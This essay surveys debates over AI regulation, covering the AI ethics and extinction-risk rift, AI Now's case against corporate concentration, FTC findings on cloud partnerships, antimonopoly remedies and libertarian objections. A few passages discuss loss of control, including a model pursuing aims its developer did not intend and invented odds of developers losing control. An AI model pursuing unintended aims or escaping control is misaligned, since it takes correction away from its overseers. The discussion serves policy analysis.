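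Häggström summarises a 2023 study by Grunewald, who found that AI ethics gained attention and resources over the rest of that year, after the open letters. Häggström cautions that other causes could explain the gain, and the release of ChatGPT is an obvious one. Nobody can observe whether the field would have gained more without the extinction debate. Lovely reports that AI safety start-ups and nonprofits received an estimated $144 million in 2022, four times as much as in 2020, but he found no comparable figure for AI ethics. Raji told him that "one side has just way more money and power than the other side", and can push its agenda more directly. The imbalance gives ethicists a real grievance, but a safety donor's money is diverted from them only if they would otherwise have received it.

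Some people in AI safety admit to part of the charge. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in 2022 that some people who work on long-term AI policy tend to ignore or minimise immediate problems. Häggström looked for the reverse complaint, that AI ethics distracts from AI safety, and found it much rarer. Safety researchers seldom object to the ethicists' work, but the demand that they stop talking about extinction frustrates them.

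### Hidden companies and indispensable experts

Hoes and Gilardi's main results measure how much people worry. They don't show whom people blame, which is the subject of the premise about AI as an agent. The philosopher Seth Lazar and the computer scientists Howard and Narayanan (2023) defended that premise in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published the day the extinction statement appeared. They argued that the greatest risks from technology have historically come from the people who control it.

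Some writing about extinction does draw attention away from the companies that build AI. Oldenburg and Papyshev find that MIRI's problem statement presents the AI systems, not their makers, as the true centres of power. A reader could finish such a text without thinking about who owns the machine. But in the same document, MIRI faults AI laboratories for failing to approach the problem seriously and calls for governments to halt or strictly regulate development. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, told Lovely that concern about extinction is "a very anti-industry belief to have", since companies that might kill everyone need very strict legal limits. The charge of deflection is therefore fair to some of the imagery, but much less fair to the policies that people who fear extinction ask for. An experiment could test the effect on readers by asking them, after they read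 the headlines, who should answer for the harm.

The premise about expertise has better support. Hanna and Bender complain that corporate laboratories use reports no outsider can check to direct regulators toward imaginary scenarios. They cite OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 could solve problems absent from its training data, although OpenAI would not describe that data. Arnold and Toner (2024), who are on the other side of the dispute, largely agree that regulators depend on developers' expertise. In *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground*, they note that developers nearly always assess the risks of their own systems, with methods that would be considered rudimentary in other sciences. Toner had seen a developer from the inside as a member of the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman in November 2023.

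But fear of extinction doesn't have to make companies the judges of the risk. At its AI safety summit in 2023, the British government asked Yoshua Bengio, an academic, to lead an international scientific report on frontier AI. Where regulators have to rely on companies, it is largely because they lack their own staff and independent access to AI systems, which they would also need to police biased hiring software.

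### Shared remedies and the critics' answer

Arnold and Toner think that ethicists and people who fear extinction can want the same rules for different reasons. They propose that governments:

- pay for more expertise and better ways of measuring what AI systems can do;
- create credible outside audits, perhaps overseen by a body like the one that supervises the auditors of American public companies;
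- track AI incidents publicly, with powers to investigate them;
- require disclosure about training data, internal tests and risk management;
- make developers liable for the damage that unreasonably risky systems cause.

Lovely adds protection for whistleblowers, which Gebru has also called for and which is a main recommendation of a white paper on frontier AI from the safety think tank GovAI. Such a law would cover an employee who reports a faked safety test and one who reports a discriminatory model equally. Liability suits present harms better, because nobody could sue after an extinction.

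In 2023, Alondra Nelson, a former adviser in the Biden White House, endorsed a working group's view that present harms and "uncertain hazards and risks on the horizon" both need urgent attention, according to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*.

The critics answer that remedies with the same name, such as audits or disclosure laws, can address quite different harms. An auditor who checks whether a model could help build a bioweapon learns nothing about whether a landlord's screening software rejects Black tenants. A disclosure law that applies only above a very high computing threshold leaves out nearly every system that an employer or a police department uses. Markus Anderljung of GovAI, who said he would like some regulation of today's most capable models, told Lovely that it would be far easier politically to impose requirements on systems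 that do not yet exist. He meant this as practical advice, but it is close to the critics' suspicion that rules about the future pass more easily because they cost companies less today.

This answer works better against particular bills than against cooperation in general. Arnold and Toner want disclosure from any developer whose systems affect people's rights or safety, which would include the developer of the tenant software. An alliance would help the ethicists only if their clauses survived the negotiations. They have some reason to doubt that, since Hanna and Bender considered the voluntary commitments that companies made at the White House in 2023 toothless and aimed at the wrong risks. Whittaker's more fundamental objection is that a company can pass every audit and still own the data and computers and control the decisions.

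### Lovely's left-wing case for taking extinction seriously

In *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, the cover story of an issue that the socialist magazine Jacobin devoted to AI, Lovely (2024) accepts the critics' view of the companies and argues that the conduct they criticize makes extinction more likely. Firms racing for market share cut corners on safety, he argues, as when Google rushed to release its chatbot Bard over the objections of employees, one of whom called it a pathological liar. The companies also want machines that can replace workers entirely, because machines need no wages or breaks. The abilities that would make these machines ideal employees are the ones that safety researchers fear. Investors would collect the profit while everyone else bore a risk they had never agreed to. Socialists already use this reasoning about pollution, and Lovely asks them to apply it to AI. If they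 refuse to discuss what future systems could do, he warns, legislators will hear about it only from people in the technology industry.

Lovely tests the suspicion of a corporate plot by looking at who signed the 2023 extinction statement. Nearly 700 people had signed by the time he wrote, most of them academics. Only one ran a publicly traded company, Dustin Moskovitz of the software firm Asana, and nobody from Amazon, Apple or IBM had signed. The list is good evidence against a campaign by the whole technology industry, but weaker evidence against the narrower charge, because the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whom the critics accuse, did sign. Lovely also discloses that he once received a journalism grant from a fund that Moskovitz's foundation helps finance, the sort of tie that makes ethicists wary of the safety movement.

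Lovely has since made the argument in a book, *Obsolete*, which OR Books describes as a plan for deciding the technology's future democratically, and Senator Bernie Sanders now makes a similar argument in Congress. The essay compares AI developers to ExxonMobil and does not ask the left to trust the companies' warnings. Exxon's scientists had established by 1977 that its product was warming the planet, and the company then lied to the public while raising its oil platforms to allow for higher seas. The comparison fits companies that understand a danger and proceed anyway, but it fits the deflection argument badly because Exxon protected itself from regulation by denying the catastrophe.

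## AI Now's argument that concentrated corporate power is the main danger

Meredith Whittaker's objection to audits is close to the founding idea of the AI Now Institute, which she helped to start in 2017. The institute holds that a few firms control the chips, cloud computing, data and distribution that AI depends on, and that this gives them power over everyone who builds or uses it. Cloud computing means renting computers in another company's data centres, and distribution means the routes to customers, such as browsers, phones and office software. On this view, a safety rule could work as intended without reducing the firms' power, which is the main problem.

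### From university research to the whole economy

The argument is older than ChatGPT. *The Steep Cost of Capture* (Whittaker, 2021) attributed the celebrated AI advances of the previous decade mainly to data and computing power held by a few large companies, rather than to fundamental scientific breakthroughs. AlexNet, the image-recognition system that set off the boom in 2012, only partly fits this account. Graduate students built it, and with a few graphics chips they beat models trained on tens of thousands of ordinary processors. But they also expected faster chips and bigger datasets to improve their results without new ideas, and large technology companies could buy more of both than any university.

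Whittaker's main concern was what the public would be able to learn about AI. Scholars who need a company's computers or data have a reason not to offend it. She compared them to American scientists during the Cold War, when the military shaped academic research and punished dissenters. In 2020, Google had told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in AI research.

AI Now's 2023 landscape report, by Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, challenged the power of the technology industry as a whole. According to AIhub's *2023 landscape* (2023), it recommended both policy reforms and action outside regulation. *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) also covered jobs, energy, public services and government. It brought together AI ethicists and antimonopoly thinkers, with contributors including Whittaker, Timnit Gebru and Barry Lynn of the Open Markets Institute, an antimonopoly group.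 The report focuses less on whether ChatGPT is useful than on whether OpenAI's power, which is tied to Microsoft's, is good for society.

### How scale leads to dependence

AI models usually perform better when developers train them with more data and computing power. The AI Now Institute calls the strategy of scaling up both the "bigger-is-better" paradigm. Dario Amodei said in April 2024 that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and that the figure would approach $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. Few companies can provide a startup with that much money and the data centres it needs, so OpenAI and Anthropic made deals with cloud companies. AI Now points out that cloud companies are the best placed to profit, because demand for AI increases demand for their computers.

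The best evidence for this part of the argument comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships. Its staff published their findings a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The table gives the sums that the companies and the press had reported by then.

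| Partnership | Investment in the developer | Developer's promised spending on the investor's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, not counting any promise tied to Amazon's latest $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

The developers had to spend much of the money on their investor's cloud, which FTC staff called circular spending. Anthropic reportedly promised to spend more with Google than Google's total investment. Such commitments lower the investor's risk. One cloud company noted in an internal document that if its partner ran out of money, it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself. A cloud company listed the large spending commitment first among its reasons for one of the deals.

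The cloud companies also gained a share of the developers' revenue, some consultation rights, and access to models and methods that could help them build competing products. One partnership effectively barred the developer from releasing a new model on its own service before offering it on the partner's cloud. Switching cloud providers is also difficult, because a developer that has adapted its models to one company's hardware must spend time and money adapting them to another's.

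Developers without such a partner had trouble getting any computing power. In 2023 one cloud company wrote internally that it was "unable to serve a growing number of startups" that needed graphics chips for short periods. A cloud company also complained that a few large customers with steep discounts were taking a disproportionate share of the scarce chips.

These documents support AI Now's account of dependence, but they do not prove harm to competition. The FTC's staff wrote that their report was not a formal legal or economic analysis, and that they did not know whether the shortage of 2023 had eased. Ferguson (2025) voted to publish the findings, but in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* he advised readers to skip the section on possible effects or to read it "with tremendous skepticism." Ferguson, a Republican, thought that AI might be the most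 significant challenge yet to the technology giants' dominance, whereas AI Now thinks the giants use it to extend that dominance. He opposed rushing to regulate AI, but he still saw a reason to watch these deals. He wanted the FTC to make sure that the giants did not take control of AI innovators to blunt the threat.

### Research and policy

AI Now also argues that this dependence gives companies influence over research and policy, but the evidence for that is thinner. The share of new AI PhDs who took jobs in industry rose from 21 percent in 2004 to almost 70 percent in 2020. That was still below the average for engineering, so the rise alone is weak evidence of capture. *Capital and CHI* (2025) extends Whittaker's idea to human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, and describes the whole field as tightly coupled with capital, but its argument is theoretical. A direct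 test would compare what researchers publish before and after they accept a company's money or computers.

The AI Now Institute calls the American government the industry's "chief enabler" under both Biden and Trump, through investment, executive authority and a failure to regulate. Its examples include data centre tax exemptions worth billions of dollars, which public agencies grant partly out of fear of losing a race with China. Its *Research* page also lists a November 2025 report on the undermining of nuclear regulation in service of AI. If the companies caused that undermining, it would be corrosive capture. But governments may also favour AI because they fear China or want economic growth, and the companies' size does not show which motive decided the policy. Carpenter and Moss's standard requires evidence of what the companies did to get the policy.

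### AGI and extinction as sales arguments

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that could match people at nearly any intellectual task. Brennan, Kak and Myers West think the promise of AGI does much to protect the industry from criticism. They call it "the argument to end all other arguments", because a machine that will solve everything seems to justify any sacrifice today. They cite Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who dismissed AI's harm to the climate on the grounds that people are not organised to solve climate change and AGI has the best chance of doing it. The term is also vague enough that companies selling AI can define it to suit themselves. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed to define AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits.

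The authors argue that warnings of extinction often have the same effect as these promises. They say the warnings make flawed systems look all-powerful, encourage an arms race with China and advertise the products they are meant to restrain. The authors call this a Streisand effect, after the singer whose attempt to suppress a photograph of her house made the photograph famous, but they do not measure it. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments support one small part of the claim, that warnings make AI look powerful, but did not test whether the headlines made anyone use AI more or invest in it.

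AI Now also relied on doubts about the technology, citing a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, published in March 2025, in which 76 percent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Those doubts have since become harder to defend. In July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement by AI company employees, said that the leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research. In a comment published with the statement, the computer scientist Dawn Song cited tests in which AI agents found and exploited flaws in real software.

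The argument about power still holds, and this may even strengthen it. *Artificial Power* presents its case as true "whether or not the technology even works well", and adds that AGI would concentrate power further if anyone achieved it. A company whose machines can do most office work has far more power over office workers than one that sells an unreliable chatbot.

AI Now objects to claims about extinction and to the people who have been allowed to define that danger, but it does not reject safety work. In April 2025 it published a report on the national security risks of weakening AI safety frameworks, and in July 2026 another on how AI agents meant for cyber defence can add to the danger. According to the AI Now Institute's *Press* page, its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, told WIRED in November 2026 that real safety concerns differ from extinction claims, which the institute considers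 unsubstantiated. She pointed to existing rigorous methods for assessing risk.

### Spending and ownership in 2026

One claim in *Artificial Power* has failed. *Artificial Power* called AI a bubble and said that no profitable uses existed or were on the horizon. Karpf (2026), though a critic of the industry, reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic has since had two profitable quarters in a row and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic estimates its total potential market at $30 trillion.

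Karpf thinks Anthropic is winning the AI race, ahead of OpenAI, which fits Ferguson's hope that newcomers would disrupt the dominant companies. But Amazon and Google invested in Anthropic and supply its computing power, so they benefit when it succeeds. Selling shares to the public would spread ownership more widely, but Anthropic would still need other companies' data centres.

Investment in AI worldwide now runs to trillions of dollars, and Kak argues that the public is already paying for a slow bailout of the companies. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a collapse like those of the railroad era could let the dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. *Artificial Power* argues similarly, in a chapter called "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose", that cloud companies collect rent while the boom lasts and keep the data centres if it ends.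 This understates the risk to cloud companies, because one that built for demand that never came would take heavy losses, though it could probably survive them better than a startup.

Distribution may become a stronger source of control. When the US government asked a court to make Google sell Chrome, OpenAI offered to buy the browser, and AI Now took this as a sign that startups cannot reach enough customers without the giants' products. The Open Markets Institute's *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* applies the concern to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for their users. If one company's agent does most of a person's shopping, that company can influence which sellers the person hears about.

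### The remedies

Brennan and colleagues propose to make AI "a fight about power, not progress." Their main recommendations are that:

- unions bargain over how employers use AI, and eventually over the direction of the technology itself;
- campaigners oppose data centres, algorithmic pricing and wage-setting, and cuts to government made in AI's name;
- legislators adopt a "zero trust" agenda, with outright bans on the most harmful uses, rules for every stage of a system's life, and evaluation by someone other than the company;
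- advocates for privacy, labour, competition and national security work together instead of on single issues;
- governments support innovation that serves the public and does not have to involve large-scale AI.

They also support antitrust enforcement, up to breaking up companies.

The campaign against data centre expansion has become the most active of these. Data centres need land, permits and electricity, and states and towns have some authority over all three even when Congress does nothing. In April 2026 AI Now published a guide for state and local governments that want to stop the expansion. In October it held a People's AI Assembly in New York with the media group More Perfect Union, where Mayor Zohran Mamdani backed a major expansion of New York's moratorium on data centres.

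This campaign conflicts with the institute's wish for more competition. The FTC's documents suggest that when chips were scarce, large customers got them and startups waited. A halt to construction would make computing power scarcer, and companies that already own data centres could charge more for it. AI Now can accept that result if its aim is less AI, but it would make it harder for new AI companies to compete.

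### Concentration and loss of control

The dangers of concentrated power and loss of control can reinforce each other, even though they compete for attention. AI Now warns that if banks, hospitals and schools all depend on one cloud provider, a single failure could stop them all. The same reasoning applies to a model that pursues aims its developer did not intend. If thousands of businesses and agencies run one company's model, they all share its faults, and a government that depends on it will hesitate to switch it off. A powerful company can also resist inspectors who might find those faults. People who fear loss of control therefore have good reason to care who owns the systems.

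The opposing argument is that strong rivalry also weakens safety. *Pacing the Frontier*, signed by employees of AI companies, says each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. In a passage that Karpf quotes with approval, Amodei warned of "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives." A single dominant developer could spend six more months on testing without losing its customers, while one of ten close rivals might not survive the delay.

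A handful of companies dominate the market and compete fiercely. Adding competitors could reduce concentration but intensify the race. Suppose that each developer has a 2 percent chance per year of losing control of a dangerous system, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is about 6 percent with three developers and about 18 percent with ten, so going from three to ten by breaking up the leaders, with no other change, would roughly triple the risk.

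But if binding rules and outside inspection cut each developer's risk from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, ten developers would together pose a risk of about 5 percent, slightly less than three unregulated ones. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why AI Now's "zero trust" rules matter more to this danger than the number of companies does. The institute would still need to establish that governments could enforce such rules on ten developers as well as on three.

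Leaving the leading companies in place so that they can slow down together has a different weakness, because the companies setting the pace would each lose money by going slower. They are also the companies whose power AI Now wants to reduce. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but still asks whether the industry should police itself.

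## What antimonopoly thinkers want from AI safety rules

Karpf's question about whether the industry should police itself is an old one in American law. Louis Brandeis, who advised Woodrow Wilson in the 1912 presidential campaign and joined the Supreme Court four years later, thought that very large companies endangered self-government as well as fair trade. Antitrust law later moved away from this view. In the 1970s, Robert Bork and other Chicago school scholars argued that the law should protect consumers, mainly from higher prices and lower output, and the Supreme Court endorsed that aim in 1979.

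Lina Khan revived Brandeis's concern in 2017 with an article on Amazon that she wrote as a law student. She argued that a company's low prices can hide its growing power over the sellers and rivals who depend on it. Tim Wu, the law professor who had proposed net neutrality in 2003, made a related case against corporate size. Both later worked for President Biden. Wu was a White House adviser, and Khan chaired the FTC when it opened its inquiry into AI partnerships.

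Suppose a cloud company gives away a chatbot that its rivals have to charge for. This is a bargain if judged by consumer prices. An antimonopoly lawyer would also ask what happens to rivals that rent their computers from the company, and which competitors will be left in five years.

### Why rules instead of lawsuits

Two law professors, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), apply these ideas to AI most fully in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They divide the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. The lower layers are the most concentrated. When they wrote, Nvidia had 80 to 95 percent of the market for AI graphics chips, and only the Dutch firm ASML made the machines needed to manufacture the most advanced chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated cloud computing.

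Narechania and Sitaraman doubt that antitrust lawsuits can deal with this. A lawsuit comes after the damage and covers one company at a time, and the Supreme Court has made several kinds of case hard to win. Someone who accuses a company of selling below cost to drive out rivals must show that it could probably recoup its losses later. In one case, AT&T's rivals complained that it charged them high wholesale prices for internet lines while selling its own internet service cheaply. The Court held that AT&T had no duty to deal with them at wholesale, so it didn't have to treat them as it treated itself. A cloud company that did the same to a rival AI developer might also win. Narechania and Sitaraman therefore want rules in place before the harm occurs.

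### The tools

Structural separation bars a company from owning businesses at two linked levels of a market. The Hepburn Act of 1906 stopped railroads from carrying most goods made by companies they had a stake in, so that they would have no reason to favour their own freight. Narechania and Sitaraman would separate the cloud from the layers above it, so Amazon, Google and Microsoft could rent out computers but not own models and applications that compete with their customers'. The rule is easy to enforce because it only requires checking whether a company owns a forbidden business. Narechania and Sitaraman would leave chips and cloud together for now, since combining them may have real benefits.

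Nondiscrimination duties let a company keep both businesses but require it to treat outside customers as it treats itself. Interoperability rules make it easier for customers to switch providers. American telephone companies, for example, must let customers take their numbers to a competitor. A common interface for AI models would similarly let a developer replace an OpenAI model with one from Google without rewriting its software.

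The Open Markets Institute puts more weight on merger control. Its *Submission to the Office of Science and Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025), sent to the Trump White House, asks enforcers to examine partnerships as well as mergers and to block them if necessary. It also recommends that dominant companies sell off business lines such as cloud computing if they are found to have broken the law. Part of the worry is about deals that are not formally mergers. In 2024 Microsoft and Google hired the founders and senior staff of the AI developers Inflection and Character.AI and licensed their technology, for an estimated $1 billion and $2.5 billion or more. The advocacy group Public Knowledge uses Facebook's purchase of Instagram to explain why timing matters. Facebook was struggling with the move to mobile phones when it bought Instagram, a rival that was thriving on them.

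The last tool is public provision. A government could run its own cloud, which would give researchers and startups an alternative and discourage private companies from overcharging. Narechania and Sitaraman warn that the proposed National AI Research Resource could do the opposite if it spent public money renting computing time in the big companies' data centres. They also suggest a cooperative research cloud owned by universities, nonprofits and government.

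### How a nondiscrimination duty would work

*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), a paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, which Sitaraman directs, contains the most detailed proposal of this kind, including a draft statute for companies that sell access to AI models. Its main example is Windsurf, a startup whose coding assistant relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic also sold its own coding assistant. In mid-2025, after reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf for $3 billion, Anthropic gave the startup less than a week's notice that it was ending direct access to several Claude models. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company was saving capacity for lasting partnerships. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI."

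Windsurf survived because it offered models from several other developers, but some of its users left. OpenAI never completed the purchase. The case shows that a supplier can badly hurt a customer at short notice, though companies in many industries refuse to supply their main competitor.

A hypothetical company rents out computers, sells access to its own model, and sells a coding assistant built on that model. It has 10,000 chips free this month. Its model team wants 8,000, a rival model developer wants 4,000, and a medical startup wants 2,000. Without an equal-access rule, the company can give its own team all 8,000 and leave the two customers with 2,000, a third of what they need. Under the rule that Narechania and Sitaraman propose for the cloud, it could cut every order by the same proportion, giving its own team about 5,714 chips, the rival 2,857, and the startup 1,429. It could also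 use a queue if its own team had to wait in it too.

Something similar has happened. Ramzanali and Rajan cite an FTC finding that a cloud company gave a startup lower priority for its best chips to serve its partner, a large model developer.

The same company would also have duties as a seller of models. If another startup used the company's model to build a competing coding assistant, the draft statute would require the company to offer that startup the same prices, speed, reliability and model versions that its own assistant gets. The company could charge more for faster service if anyone could buy it on the same terms. It could not cut the startup off for joining a competitor, or use the startup's confidential business data to copy its product. It would also have to publish its prices and its policies on refusing service.

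The price rule would still let a company subsidize its own products. If access costs $10 per million words, the startup pays $10, while the company's own coding team only moves $10 from one account to another. The company could use profits from the model to run its assistant at a loss for years while charging everyone the same price. Separation would prevent this because the two businesses would have different owners. Narechania and Sitaraman accept that neutrality is harder to police than separation and may be only second best. A regulator has to monitor conduct, and customers may be afraid to report a company they depend on.

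A model company must also be able to cut off a customer who seems to be designing a weapon, and Ramzanali and Rajan intend exceptions for crime, security threats and foreign adversaries. But a company that wanted to hurt a competitor could call it a security risk, so somebody would have to check such claims. The draft's clause on malicious activity was meant to let companies protect against such activity, but read literally, it only means that the law does not require them to.

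### Licences, and who writes the rules

None of this is an argument against regulation. The Open Markets Institute attacked the Trump administration's deregulatory stance and told the administration that concentration in AI hurts innovation "far more than regulation does". In *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, Sitaraman complains that the debate over AI regulation has mostly been about safety and has neglected market structure.

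Narechania and Sitaraman suggest that a government could keep AI away from people who would misuse it by licensing everyone who uses the cloud or model layer, or by making the companies in those layers liable for what their customers do. Sam Altman, by contrast, had proposed licensing developers. Narechania and Sitaraman concede in a footnote that the compliance burden might raise barriers to entry, which is also the libertarian objection.

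They do object to letting the industry write its own rules. They cite Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, who observed that self-regulation lets companies set standards to suit their private interests. They also oppose waiting to regulate, because an industry that has had time to grow has more political power to delay, weaken or block government proposals. Ramzanali and Rajan are similarly skeptical that their own proposal, neutrality, would work if it were voluntary. Model companies would have little reason to adopt it without pressure, and voluntary schemes are often bad at finding violations.

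The school also criticizes safety duties that leave ownership as it is. Narechania and Sitaraman give the example of software that diagnoses cancer. If one company controls the data needed to build it, that company can charge more and spend less on accuracy, because hospitals have no other supplier. A testing requirement might catch the worst errors, but it would not give the company a competitor. Narechania and Sitaraman do not promise that competition will cure bias or inaccuracy, and they want rules on both safety and market structure. Most of their examples are ordinary harms like this one. Extending the point to catastrophes takes a further argument, because customers can compare two diagnostic programs but cannot easily tell which developer is more likely to lose control of its model.

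Stigler's followers can reply that public utility law, from which the school takes its tools, is also meant to prevent "destructive competition", and that this was part of the reason for having a Civil Aeronautics Board. Narechania and Sitaraman acknowledge that a badly aimed rule can keep newcomers out. However, separation and nondiscrimination rules differ from what the board did to airlines, because they put duties on companies already in the market and do not require newcomers to ask permission. Setting prices is riskier, because a cloud company has a strong reason to win over a regulator that decides what it may charge.

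### Disagreements within the school

Antimonopoly thinkers disagree about whether a model company should be allowed to build applications at all. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, would allow this under a duty of fair treatment. The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* lists a ban on model companies entering other AI markets as one option. Neither approach has gained much support from governments. The European Union's Digital Markets Act already forbids large platforms to favour their own products, but Ramzanali and Wheeler note that the European Commission decided not to extend it to generative AI.

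Antimonopoly thinkers also disagree about free software. Narechania and Sitaraman think dominant companies often use it to extend their reach, as Google did with Android, and that free models will still run on the big companies' clouds. The Open Markets Institute wants the government to pay for fully open models as a check on those companies, and Khan has also spoken in favor of open-weight models.

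Treating AI as a utility can conflict with making the industry more competitive. Utility regulation usually accepts one dominant company and controls its prices, while merger control and public clouds are meant to create more rivals. The tools fit together better if a government applies utility rules to the cloud and promotes competition among the companies that rent from it.

### Competition and supervision

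More rivals could make the race faster and more dangerous, but not all of the school's proposals would add developers. If Google had to give up its AI models, Gemini would have a new owner and the number of frontier developers would stay the same. The race could still speed up a little, because the new company would lack Google's advertising profits and might release products sooner to pay its bills. Public computing and equal access to chips, by contrast, are meant to let more developers in. A government worried about racing could require such separation and reserve its public computers for research.

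A few companies are also easier to monitor than many. A regulator with 60 inspectors could put 20 in each of three companies, but only six in each of ten. Three companies could also agree on a slowdown more easily than ten. Competition law limits such agreements, however, and whether to exempt them became a separate dispute in 2026.

Antimonopoly thinkers make two arguments about AI safety rules. The first is that inspectors achieve little if the company they inspect can get their budget cut, and very large companies are the most able to do that. The second is that AI can be supervised at the layer where there are few companies anyway. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest aiming rules against misuse at the bottlenecks that everyone has to pass through. Three cloud companies could check who is training very large models, however many developers there were. They would be more trustworthy if they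 were barred from developing models themselves, because they would then have no model of their own to favour over a competitor's, though they would still have a reason to keep big customers. This arrangement would miss developers who own their data centres, so it works best while most developers rent.

### Barnett's case that the market already works

Jonathan Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, rejects the antimonopoly diagnosis. His paper *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (2026) compares regulators who investigate young AI markets to the police in the film *Minority Report*, who arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed. He points out that Nokia and BlackBerry looked unbeatable in mobile phones until the iPhone arrived.

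Barnett's theoretical argument comes from the Chicago school. If customers will pay at most $100 for a job that needs both computing and a model, and competing model developers charge their cost of $30, a company with a monopoly on computing can charge $70 and take all the profit. Buying a model developer would not raise the $100 limit, so a monopolist that buys one probably expects to work more efficiently. Barnett accepts an exception for purchases meant to shut out a competitor that is at least as efficient. The government's 1990s case against Microsoft, over its treatment of the Netscape browser, involved that kind of exclusion.

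Barnett finds that the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI has not shut out rivals in this way. Microsoft was at first OpenAI's only cloud provider, but in January 2025 it kept only a right of first refusal, which it gave up that October. OpenAI has made deals with Oracle, Google and CoreWeave and has licensed its chatbot to Apple. In December 2025 ChatGPT had about 75 percent of the American chatbot market, and Google's Gemini had almost 6 percent. He argues that OpenAI might never have entered the market without Microsoft's money, and that regulators who obstruct such partnerships could leave AI development to the tech giants alone.

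The facts about exclusivity are strong evidence that Microsoft did not lock OpenAI in. They are weaker evidence that other startups can avoid lock-in, because OpenAI gained the freedom to use other providers after it had become one of the most sought-after customers in the world. If a developer can enter the market only with a giant's money, it has the kind of dependence that worries the AI Now Institute. Microsoft also relaxed its terms during and after investigations by American, British and European authorities, so the scrutiny Barnett criticises may have produced some of the openness he describes.

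Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, make a different argument, based on technology. A natural monopoly is a market that one company can serve more cheaply than two. Using figures close to theirs, suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and $5 billion a year to run for everyone who wants it. One company could serve the market for $6 billion, but two would need $7 billion because each has to train a model. If customers pay $13 billion a year, two companies splitting the market equally would each take in $6.5 billion and spend $3.5 billion. Training two models is wasteful, but both companies can survive. This calculation leaves out research, which companies must keep funding to stay at the frontier and which is a large part of why the leading developers were losing money.

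Goldstein and Salib also argue that followers catch up fast. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, while the Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending about $5 million to train a better model the following year. Barnett cites an estimate of around $500 million once DeepSeek's development and infrastructure are included, and concludes that entry is still very expensive. Goldstein and Salib answer similar criticism by saying that others can now copy the result without repeating the research. They oppose utility-style regulation because they think nobody, including the government, can predict which line of AI research will pay off. But they confine their argument to models and grant that chips and cloud computing look considerably more concentrated. Narechania and Sitaraman most want to intervene in those layers, so the two pairs disagree less than their papers' titles suggest.

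Goldstein and Salib are affiliated with the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 extinction statement. Their argument is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety is easier when there are few companies. If anyone with modest funds can match the most advanced models in six months, a regulator will soon have many developers to oversee, whatever it does about market structure.

Ramzanali and Rajan answer that a changing leader can still be a monopolist. They call this a "serial monopoly", in which each company dominates for a few months after a major release and can use that time to squeeze the businesses that depend on it. The figures they cite for business spending on models can support either side. OpenAI's share fell from half the market at the end of 2023 to 27 percent in 2025, when Anthropic led with 40 percent and Google had 21. The leader had changed within two years, but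 these three companies together had 88 percent. Ramzanali and Rajan add that if models become better than people at improving models, whichever company is ahead at that point might never be caught. Goldstein and Salib's case depends on the followers staying about six months behind, so a lead that kept growing would be the clearest sign that their case was wrong.

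## The venture and libertarian argument that safety rules shut out startups

Goldstein and Salib expect new developers to keep catching up with the leaders. Many venture capitalists and libertarian policy advocates agree, as long as safety rules don't prevent it. They fear that compliance costs would shut out small companies, and would rather leave AI development unregulated and punish people who misuse AI systems.

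### Baptists, bootleggers and Little Tech

Marc Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) is the best-known version of this argument. It appeared in June 2023, a week after the heads of three leading AI companies signed the extinction statement. The essay borrows a distinction that economists draw from the history of Prohibition, between "Baptists", who wanted to ban alcohol because they believed it was ruining the country, and "bootleggers", who made fortunes selling it illegally once it was banned. In Andreessen's account, the Baptists of AI sincerely fear disaster, while the bootleggers are chief executives who would earn more if regulation created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" and kept out startups and open-source developers.

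Andreessen thinks the bootleggers usually win, and that they use the Baptists as cover even when the Baptists are right. Scott Alexander's evidence that many of the warnings are sincere therefore does little to rebut this version of the charge. But Andreessen weakens it by counting salaried safety researchers and ethicists as bootleggers because they are "paid to be doomers", since the same test would make an investor who profits from AI startups a bootlegger for the other side.

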